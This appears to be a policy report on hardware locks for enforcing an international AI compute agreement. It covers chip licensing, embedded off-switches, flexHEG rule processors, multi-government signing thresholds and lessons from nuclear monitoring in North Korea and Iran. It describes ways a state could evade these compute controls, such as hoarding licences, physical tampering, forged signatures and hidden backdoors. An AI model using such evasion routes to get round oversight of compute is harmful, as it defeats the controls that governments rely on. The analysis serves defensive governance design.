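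For monitoring equipment to make leaving an AI agreement harder, the chips would have to be unable to run without it. Baker and colleagues describe chips and sealed servers with a form of operating licence, which slow down unless they regularly receive a signed confirmation that their recent work followed the rules. A state that unplugged the monitor would then have to break this licensing lock before it could use its hardware. Harack and colleagues expect that engineers might easily bypass simple locks on server racks, but that a mature lock built into the chip could be extremely difficult to get around.

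As with any operating licence, the lock makes leaving harder only if someone else issues the confirmations. Baker and colleagues offer a compromise in which the monitored state would issue its own confirmations, and the other parties could see each one but not refuse it. The other parties could then no longer shut down a member's chips in an unrelated dispute, but they also could not delay a member that left.

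## Chips that stop without a renewed licence

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licensing lock with three parts. A licence allows the chip a set amount of computing, a meter counts how much the chip has used, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Researchers call this *offline licensing* because the chip checks the licence itself and needs no network connection while it runs.

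Two American research organisations proposed renewable licences for chips in January 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) described a security module that would stop a chip from working unless it had valid firmware and, where the rules required one, an up-to-date operating licence. RAND described a version that would slow the chip but not stop it.

### A licence check in firmware

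Petrie (2024) published the first detailed design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Petrie wanted a simple mechanism that would make smuggled chips useless and could be deployed on chips within a year, ideally as a firmware update.

Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles (the ticks of the signal that paces a chip's work). A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at very roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last just under seven days.

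The chip then works as follows:

1. At start-up, secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a licence with a valid signature, the right chip's name and a higher serial number than any the chip has used before.
3. If there is none, the chip asks for a licence and does no computing.
4. If there is one, the chip records the serial number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the allowed cycles to its meter.
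5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the security features a licence check requires. One is rollback protection, a counter that can only go up and that blocks firmware older than a set version. Without it, an owner could reinstall firmware from before the licence check existed.

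The design is weaker against a state that leaves. If a version of the firmware has a flaw, the manufacturer can issue a corrected version and raise the counter, but a chip that never installs the correction stays open to attack. A member must install corrections to get more licences, but a state that has left can ignore them. It could also keep its chips running on licences it had saved. To prevent hoarding, Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

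The chipmaker's key is another weak point, because anyone who holds it can sign firmware that leaves out the licence check. Petrie also accepts that physical attacks could defeat the design, though they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### A chip that slows to one per cent

Ansari describes RAND's version as cutting a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial service that sells customers licences to unlock functions in their Intel processors.

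One per cent of normal performance is almost nothing to someone with a few smuggled chips, but a state with a million H100s would keep the equivalent of 10,000. On the assumptions used earlier, those could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days and the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 in about three. In practice the state would take longer, since a million slowed chips are much harder to coordinate than 10,000 at full speed. Still, a fixed percentage is a poor choice for a treaty because it leaves the most computing power to the states with the most chips.

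O'Gara and colleagues note that the throttle might instead restrict only one function, such as memory transfers. A throttle on the links between chips would slow large training runs most, while a hospital using a few chips to read scans might hardly notice. The state might then try to train with less communication between chips, as developers of distributed training already do.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

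A firmware check sits in one place, so a single successful attack can unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. If any of these operations stops working, the chip produces faulty results.

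Every block runs its own licence check:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's *usage allowance* is zero.
2. The block generates a random number 128 bits long.
3. The chip collects these numbers from its blocks and sends them out, probably through the owner, to whoever authorises its use.
4. The authoriser signs each number with a private key. The signed number is the licence.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid and matches the number the block sent, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
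6. The allowance falls by one with every operation the block performs.
7. At zero, the block halts the piece of the chip that it controls.

The random number prevents old licences from being reused, because each licence works for only one number and the chance that a block will produce that number again is negligible. Licences are also harder to hoard than in the firmware design, because nobody can obtain one for a number that the block hasn't generated yet.

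The circuits are small. The signature check takes most of the space, at about 9,000 logic gates, so a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5 per cent of them.

If each block needed a new licence every week, a million chips would need ten billion licences a week, or about 17,000 a second. Ordinary servers can sign that many, but the private key would be in constant use, which would make it harder to protect than a key kept in a vault.

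Petrie made each block a deadman's switch because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. A state could isolate its chips in this way before leaving an agreement, but they would still stop without a renewed licence.

Operators of secure military sites would dislike the licence requests. Each request sends about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the building, and a guard can't easily tell whether it contains random numbers or encrypted secrets.

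### When a million chips would stop

Suppose a state has one million governed chips, each as powerful as an H100, and a full allowance lasts seven days at full use. The state leaves the agreement, and the remaining parties stop signing licences that day.

A state that can choose when to leave the agreement will do so just after a renewal. If every chip has just renewed its licence, all of them will run for a week and then stop together. In that week they could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations, 24 times the EU's threshold, which they would pass in seven hours.

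Staggered renewal takes away that choice. If a seventh of the chips renew each day, the time left on their licences ranges from almost none to almost seven days, with an average of three and a half. When renewals end, about a seventh of the original chips stop working each day. Half have stopped by the middle of the fourth day and all by the end of the seventh, so over that week the state gets half as much computing as before.

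| Full allowance | Computing left if all chips have just renewed | Computing left if renewals are staggered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.14 × 10^25 operations | 0.07 × 10^25 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 7 days | 24 × 10^25 | 12 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 104 × 10^25 | 52 × 10^25 |

These totals are more certain than the dates, because the allowance in the embedded design limits operations rather than days. An idle chip keeps its remaining allowance, so the state could run a tenth of its chips at a time and stretch a week's allowance over ten weeks, as long as the waiting chips stayed switched on. Any chip that lost power would restart with no allowance and need a new licence to compute again, so a blackout could erase the whole reserve at once.

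A member could also build up a larger reserve before it left. If the authoriser sent a full week's allowance every week and the chips ran at half speed, the chips would hold an extra six months' worth after a year. A cap on the allowance in each block would prevent this.

Short licences leave a departing state less time to use its chips, but they are riskier for the states that stay. A cable break, a cyberattack on the licence servers or an administrative mistake would start to shut down a member's chips within hours. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which gives engineers time to restore the connection, use a satellite link or carry the licences in on a storage device.

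Staggering makes this problem worse, because some chips are always close to running out of allowance. To survive a three-day failure without any chips stopping, a member would have to renew each one while it still had three days left. If renewals were spread evenly, the average chip would then hold five days' allowance. A state that left the agreement could use all of that allowance, including the reserve meant to protect honest members from accidents.

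The parties could shorten a state's licences once it gives notice that it is leaving. Under a 12-month notice period like the one in the MIRI draft, they might move that state from weekly to daily licences for its last months and accept more interruptions. The average allowance would have to be under seven hours to keep a million chips below 10^25 operations after the exit. But a state that left without notice would still have its full reserve.

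### Against a state with years to spare

A state that has left the agreement no longer fears discovery, so its chips are in a setting that CNAS's researchers call "openly adversarial". Petrie designed the embedded switch mainly to resist a weaker opponent, a secret non-state project with about $1 billion. His "ambitious" threat model is a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them. He lists countermeasures for this case, but the claim that they would work rests on argument, not on attempts to break a finished chip.

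The argument is strongest for attacks on individual chips. An attacker usually needs only one success, but here has to disable most of the thousands of blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them, and then repeat this on the next chip. Ansari agrees that a state with specialised laboratories could alter single chips but finds it implausible that it would alter thousands.

The state might not need to unlock many chips, though. Ten thousand chips out of a million would be enough to reach 10^25 operations in about a month. Unlocking that many would take its laboratories nearly three years at ten chips a day, but just over three months at a hundred a day. Nobody knows which rate is realistic, so it is unclear whether the lock would impose a serious delay. Since AI chips are useful for only a few years, a three-year delay would come close to depriving the state of its chips for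 good.

Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough. Experience with bank cards suggests that defences against someone who measures or disturbs a circuit from outside take extra space, power and design effort. This objection is more about the resources the blocks need than about whether the approach can work. Even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would use only 2.5 per cent of an H100's transistors.

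Redundancy does not protect against a flaw that all the blocks share. If the licence-checking circuit has a logical flaw, 10,000 copies have the same flaw, and a method that bypasses one may bypass them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block in the same chip.

Sabotage during design or manufacture could also affect many chips at once. Ansari considers it the more serious threat from a state, because one hidden change could spread through a whole production run. The other parties could audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it. They would have to do this before the chips entered service, because a state that had left the agreement would be unlikely to supply samples.

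### If someone can forge the signature

The most damaging failure would be a break in the mathematics behind the licence signatures. Petrie's main design relies on the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a widely used signature method that is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A state that could do so would be able to sign its own licences, and every chip with that public key would accept them without the state having to open any chips.

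Building the public key into the wiring makes this worse. Petrie put the key there so that nobody could change it by accident or by tampering, which also means that the chip must be replaced if the cryptographic method fails. Firmware is easier to correct while a state is still in the agreement, but a chip's first check on its firmware is usually fixed in hardware too and could depend on the same mathematics.

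This worry stopped being remote in December 2026. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the systems and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery was new and valid (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

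Several specialists suspect that the discovery concerns elliptic curves. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their accounts. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a major cryptography library, inferred from official guidance that the discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit curves that works without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers sometimes use that word for an attack that is faster than expected but still requires too much computation to carry out. No government has confirmed any of this. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

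ECDSA often runs on 256-bit curves, so a licensing scheme would be vulnerable if the suspicion is right. Whitehouse reassured the public that he expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals, but that domain includes a state leaving an AI agreement. Such a state could also justify spending enormous sums on an attack, because one private key might unlock a million chips. Using a different key for each batch of chips, as Petrie suggests, would multiply that cost.

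A designer starting today could use a *post-quantum* signature, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But some of them depend on mathematical structures called lattices, and Anthropic said that results from its own AI, published three days earlier, "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Post-quantum signatures also tend to need more data than ECDSA, so Petrie's estimate of the circuit's size may not hold for them.

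Government advice now favours *cryptographic agility*, the ability to change algorithms without replacing equipment. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) explains that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. A design with a key fixed in silicon has almost none of this agility.

Petrie foresaw the danger and proposed combining blocks that would not all fail together. Some would use post-quantum signatures. Others would share a secret key with the authoriser, which avoids public-key mathematics but leaves a secret inside the chip for an attacker to find. A third kind would store 10,000 secret bits and use no cryptography. Each monthly licence would have to reproduce 50 bits that the block had picked at random. After five years, old licences would have revealed about half the bits, and an attacker guessing the rest of a licence once per second would need about a year to forge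 it. A state that broke ECDSA could then bypass only some of the blocks, and the others would still stop the chip.

### Years before the chips exist

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could produce a rough version of the firmware lock in three months and a sturdier one in six. Hardware would take longer. CNAS researchers, cited by Ansari, estimated that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to rely on firmware locks and inspections until the early 2030s.

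A lock that relied on ECDSA alone might be out of date by then. A US executive order from June 2026 requires agencies to move the digital signatures in their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2031, before the chips would be in wide use.

Work in 2026 has remained largely theoretical. In April, Ansari cited an earlier review that had found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. In August, *Resourced Authority* (2026) set out a mathematical model for governing AI agents. It suggested that offline licensing hardware could put the model into practice, with the holder of the signing key as the governing authority. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who support a global pause on AI training, acknowledge in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that some of the hardware they would rely on isn't ready to deploy.

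Chips already sold are largely outside the scheme, because nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that a significant fraction of the world's computing power would stay beyond any hardware controls during a long transition. That fraction might shrink quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had a lock, the unlocked chips would make up less than 4 per cent of the total after four years.

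But a state's breakout time depends on how many unlocked chips it has, not on their share of the total. A state that began the transition with a million unlocked chips would still have them four years later, except for any that had failed or been scrapped, and could still use them to perform 10^25 operations in about seven hours. Waiting for better hardware increases the number of unlocked chips. At the same rate of growth, the stock would be three to four times today's after 18 months of development and about 28 times today's after four years.

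A treaty could require members to retire their old chips, hand them over, or install the firmware lock on them. Petrie suggests making the firmware update a condition of warranties and future purchases, with a signed report from each chip to prove it was installed. The older chips would then have the weaker lock, and a state that expected to leave could set some aside before the update arrived.

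## Chip rules that several governments must sign

An operating licence switches a whole chip on or off, regardless of what it is computing. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, is a proposed security system that would check each computing job against a set of rules. It would accept new rules only if enough governments had signed them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea and was written for ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research.

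### The processor and its enclosure

Each AI chip would share a sealed box with a small second computer, the *guarantee processor*. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record, check and block jobs.

An agreement might forbid using more than 10^26 operations to train any model. Thousands of chips work on one model, so no single chip has a record of the total. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that whenever one chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor should attach a list of every chip that contributed to the data and how many operations each performed. The receiving processor would merge this list with its own, and the job would stop when the sum reached the limit. An owner might try to evade this by saving the half-trained model and feeding it back in as new data.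 Petrie and Aarne therefore propose delaying large amounts of unexplained data for about three months, so that a training run using ten times the limit would take more than two years.

The enclosure would contain sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. A battery would keep the sensors working if the owner cut the power. If the sensors detected tampering, the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys. It could also destroy the chip, for example by discharging large capacitors into it.

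Signs of tampering would expose a state that cheats in secret, but they would not stop one that openly breaks a treaty. Against such a state, Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure must destroy the chip before anyone can bypass the rules. The state might assign thousands of experts to the task. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products on sale had the highest rating under the US standard for this kind of hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. They still expect that a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

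Maintenance would also be awkward. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, often by faulty hardware. Technicians can't repair a chip inside a box that destroys its contents when opened, so data centres would need spares.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started work on them. Adapting the card that connects chips to the data-centre network might take two to four years, but an attacker could disconnect a separate card more easily than a built-in processor.

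### What a leaving state can do with its chips

A verification-based agreement uses FlexHEG hardware only to report what chips do. A *ruleset-based* agreement relies on the hardware to block forbidden jobs as well. The two kinds of agreement would work very differently on the day a state left.

Under a verification-based agreement, a state that left could immediately use all its chips for forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this a "compute overhang". A state that had used a million H100s for permitted work for years could change the software and pass 10^25 operations in about seven hours. The remaining parties could do the same with their own chips, so a very fast AI race might replace the agreement.

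Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state's chips would keep blocking forbidden jobs after it left, because the state could not change the rules without other governments' signatures. This is stricter than an operating licence, which lets a leaving state use its remaining allowance for anything it likes.

The state would have to break the enclosures or find chips without guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues accept that a state with its own chip industry could leave gradually by making ungoverned chips. If its factories delivered the equivalent of 10,000 H100s a month and it used them immediately, it would reach 10^25 operations about six weeks after deliveries began. At 1,000 a month, it would need more than four months. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the parties could spread the chip supply chain among themselves so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone.

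These delays depend on the chips detecting forbidden work. A processor can count operations, but it can't detect whether someone searching for software flaws intends to repair or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect an agreement to combine a few firm rules with reporting on everything else. If a state left the agreement, the reports would stop and only the firm rules would still constrain it.

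Petrie and colleagues also describe a milder option, the *binding commitment*. A government would place its own chips under rules that it could not remove for a fixed period, and would renew those rules before they expired. If it always renewed with three months left, a failure to renew would give the other parties three months' warning before the rules stopped applying.

### How a chip accepts new rules

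During assembly, the manufacturer would load the public keys of the approving governments into each guarantee processor. New rules would arrive as a firmware file, and the processor would then:

1. compute a short fingerprint of the file;
2. check each signature against the listed keys, ignoring unknown signers and repeats;
3. install the file if at least *k* of the *n* listed governments had signed it, and otherwise keep the old rules.

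If a change needs signatures from *k* of *n* governments, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing to sign. When *k* equals *n*, every government has a veto. An update can also change *k* or the list of governments.

Owners would be tempted to ignore stricter rules, so each ruleset would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip with expired rules would lock. But if governments then failed to agree on new rules, every chip in the world could lock. To avoid this, Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every approving government to sign new rules but lets a smaller number, such as a majority, extend the existing ones.

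If one signature were enough for an extension, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data centre. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. One remedy is to keep each government's private key in a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting files.

### Five signatories, one departure

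Suppose governments A, B, C, D and E each hold one key, and E leaves the agreement. E's key still works, because the chips check signatures and not treaty membership.

| Signatures needed for new rules | Can E block new rules alone? | Can the other four change the rules? | States that could jointly free their own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Yes | No | All five |
| 4 of 5 | No | Yes, if all four agree | Any four |
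| 3 of 5 | No | Yes, if three of them agree | Any three |

If all five governments must sign, E can block any change to the rules. The others can't tighten them, loosen them to compete with E, or install security fixes. They can't remove E's key either, because that is also a rule change. The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance that four signatures are enough to remove a member that has left, but the veto would then be worth little. A chip can't check whether a member has left, so any four governments could expel the fifth and then write the rules without it.

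Whether E could also shut down the others' chips depends on how many signatures an extension needs:

- **Five:** E can refuse to sign, and every chip, including its own, locks within three months.
- **Three:** The other four can keep the old rules in force, and E would need two allies to stop them. E's chips would also keep running if it obtained a copy of the extension, unless the parties had tied extensions to particular chips.
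- **One:** E can extend the old rules for its own chips indefinitely.

Operating licences raise a similar problem. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But if E were one of those states, it could keep licensing its own chips after leaving the agreement.

If new rules needed only four of the five signatures, E could no longer block them alone. A, B, C and D would all have to agree, so each would have a veto until they removed E's key and lowered the threshold. They could also write rules that disadvantage E, for instance by slowing a type of chip that only E used much. E could decline to install the new rules, but its old ones would soon expire.

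The other four could do the same to a loyal member whose technology they wanted. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on vetoes for this reason. Major states are therefore most likely to accept an arrangement that lets a leaving state freeze everyone's rules.

A *baseline ruleset* would make these disputes less dangerous. Chips with expired rules would fall back to a limited set of permissions, such as work on small clusters or running models that governments had already approved as safe. A hospital could keep using its diagnostic software during a deadlock, and some states might then accept losing their veto. However, nobody could force owners to correct a flaw in the baseline, so a state that found a loophole could keep using it after leaving. A generous baseline would also make leaving easier, even if it had no flaws.

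Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as only "speculative" because no prototype exists. Designers have not yet decided who should hold the keys, how to protect them, or what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

### If one state finds a flaw

Aarne and Petrie are especially worried that one state might secretly discover a software flaw that unlocks a very large number of chips at once. Such a flaw could free a country's whole stock of chips before other states noticed, whereas physical tampering would probably free chips slowly enough to give those states time to respond.

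In the five-state example, E would then be the only state without limits. If it had a veto, it could refuse to sign looser rules that would let the others catch up. If extensions needed its signature too, it could let the others' chips lock while its own kept running. The remaining parties would have to break into their own hardware to respond.

Aarne and Petrie think that this possibility alone could make a ruleset-based agreement unacceptable to many important states. In their simple game-theory model, a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, because the other states could abandon the limits as soon as they detected a violation. Binding rules make it harder for a state to leave, but if one does escape them, they still restrict the states that stay. Requiring four signatures would ease this problem, since the remaining parties could release their own chips as soon as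 all four agreed.

### What software proofs can and cannot settle

A *machine-checked proof* is a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification for every input the proof covers, with each step verified by a computer. Dalrymple, who devised the original flexHEG concept, is optimistic about such methods. Dalrymple's *flexHEG* (2025) cites a project run from 2013 to 2017 by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which showed that engineers could build software without exploitable bugs.

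The labour needed to prove software correct used to be a serious obstacle. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Aarne and Petrie list seL4 among the open-source projects that flexHEG designers might build on. AI models can now write many such proofs, so they take much less human labour.

Making proofs of software correctness easier to produce would help most with the code that checks signatures, counts operations and installs updates. Rival governments could run the proof checker themselves instead of trusting whoever wrote the code. They could also demand a new proof with every update, which would be impractical if each proof took years. This would make it less likely that a software flaw frees one state's chips from the rules, which weakens one of the main objections to binding rules.

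The proofs would not show that the specification was wise, since a program can count operations perfectly and still enforce a limit that is too high. They also would not protect the chip from physical attack. If someone disturbs a processor's voltage just as it checks a signature, the processor may accept a forged signature even though its software is correct. Designers can repeat the check to make this harder, but a state with a good laboratory could try other attacks on the circuits. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* warns that there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring unless its security extends down to the hardware.

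### Components built by rivals

A government might also suspect that the maker of the guarantee processor had hidden a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie propose that two rival blocs each build a processor to the same specification and that every chip carry both. The chip would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor could not bypass the rules unless the other had a matching one. The duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

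This would stop either bloc from secretly escaping the rules, but it would also let either bloc stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority. No single maker could then stop a chip, though any two working together could bypass the rules.

Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips. If there were 10,000 sabotaged chips, enough to reach 10^25 operations in about a month, inspectors would almost certainly pick at least one, but they would still have to recognise the alteration.

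Two processors still need an enclosure that both sides trust, because an attacker who reached the circuit that compares them could disable the comparison. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, or having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. They would not let a bloc build its rival's guarantee processors, because it could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism that would let it restrict the rival's chips.

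## Nuclear monitoring equipment in North Korea and Iran

The chip locks described so far are mostly untested, but governments have long experience with monitoring equipment in nuclear plants. North Korea rejected its monitoring equipment and later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran has ended most of the monitoring at its plants in stages, but is still a member of the treaty.

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, relies heavily on seals and cameras. A typical seal is a wire looped through a door or lid and closed with a numbered metal cap. Anyone with wire cutters can break the seal, but inspectors will see that it was broken. Like most of the proposed data-centre equipment, seals and cameras do not stop the facility they monitor from running.

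### North Korea's exit

North Korea (DPRK) joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the inspectors soon found a mismatch between its declared plutonium and its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had undeclared plutonium. After a long crisis, North Korea agreed in October 1994 to freeze its main nuclear site at Yongbyon, and the United States promised to arrange new power reactors in return. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to check the freeze.

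The deal fell apart in late 2002. The US said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme, and the consortium building the new reactors suspended deliveries of fuel oil. On December 12, North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. North Korea argued that the freeze was a matter between itself and the US. The IAEA replied that a separate safeguards agreement still required monitoring.

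North Korea then removed the equipment itself, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002). On December 21, North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day they cut the seals and disabled the cameras at a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium. By December 24 they had done the same at the plant that could extract the plutonium. The IAEA later recounted that its inspectors watched staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall, and that the inspectors took the cut seals and the tapes from 15 cameras back to Vienna.

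| North Korea's step | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2002: announces the end of the freeze | IAEA asks it to leave the equipment alone | Same day |
| December 21: starts cutting seals | IAEA protests by letter | Same day |
| December 27: orders inspectors to leave | IAEA board calls for cooperation on January 6 | 10 days |
| January 11, 2003: withdrawal takes effect, by its own account | IAEA board refers the case to the UN Security Council on February 12 | 32 days |
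| Late February: restarts the reactor, according to US officials | Security Council expresses "concern" on April 9 | About 6 weeks |
| October 9, 2006: first nuclear test | Security Council imposes sanctions on October 14 | 5 days |

The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea gave one day. It had first announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the decision that June, just before the notice period ended. It now claimed that only the last day of that period remained. Neither the treaty's members nor the Security Council ever issued an agreed statement on whether this was valid.

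Monitoring equipment returned to Yongbyon in July 2007, after North Korea agreed in talks with five other governments to shut the site down. In September 2008 North Korea asked the IAEA to remove the seals from the reprocessing plant, and in April 2009 it ended all cooperation. It tested a second bomb the following month.

### Iran's retreat in stages

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The US left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring measures.

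The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes a temporary arrangement under which the extra cameras and meters at first kept running, but their data stayed in Iran under seal. The IAEA hoped to recover the data if Iran returned to the agreement. Until then, the cameras could record a violation without the IAEA learning of it. In June 2021, an incident at a workshop for centrifuge parts damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Replacement cameras were not installed until that December, and the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in between.

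On June 8, 2022, the IAEA's board censured Iran over unexplained uranium at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran announced the removal of monitoring equipment that its ordinary safeguards agreement didn't require, and inspectors began taking it down on June 9. The order covered 27 cameras. Around 40 others, which the agreement did require, were to stay, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

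In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its ordinary safeguards obligations too. On June 12 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the US later joined in. Inspectors have still not seen the plant. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

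Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones. The US and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and the IAEA then stopped its verification work there, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). In the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station.

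Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but that it can't discuss monitoring while the US president threatens further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Its ambassador told the board that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect (Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). He has a point about the Isfahan plant, since the bombing began on the day of the planned visit, but that doesn't explain why Iran ordered the cameras out three years earlier. The US, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors from the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iranian members of parliament have debated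 leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors can't weigh every container of uranium every week, so they measure each one once, seal it and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, they can assume the earlier measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*.

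After a gap in the record, inspectors can measure a store of uranium again if it is still there. But they can't recover a count of centrifuge parts made during the gap, because someone may have moved the parts to a hidden plant. In 2022 the IAEA said it might be able to check Iran's declarations if the gap lasted no more than three to four weeks. After a longer gap, it would need much more intrusive inspections. It could no longer be fully confident that Iran would declare all the centrifuges, uranium concentrate and heavy water it had produced since February 2021.

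Since the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA has also been unable to check Iran's most dangerous nuclear material, a stock it estimates at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent.

Inspectors who returned after a gap could recount the AI chips and compare serial numbers, but they could not determine what the chips had computed in the meantime. A forbidden training run produces a file that fits on a few disks. Allowing a four-week gap would also be far too lenient, since a large cluster could finish a forbidden run in days.

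Iran's sealed data also suggests that an AI agreement should have monitoring records copied abroad as the equipment produces them. A state can withhold records stored at home when it leaves, but the other parties would still have everything up to the last delivery.

### How breakout estimates changed

In nuclear practice, breakout time usually means the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on how many centrifuges the state has, how good they are, how much uranium it starts with, and how enriched that uranium already is. Building a usable weapon is a separate task, some of which a state can do in parallel.

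The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) collects the official American estimates for Iran. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) adds the estimates from before and after the strikes.

| Date | Enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | Building a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2015 agreement | At least a year | About a year |
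| Spring 2022 | As little as one week | About a year, not counting the uranium |
| May–June 2025, before the strikes | Probably less than one week | Nine months |
| Summer 2025, after the strikes | Unclear | A year |
| May 2026 | Unclear | Unchanged |

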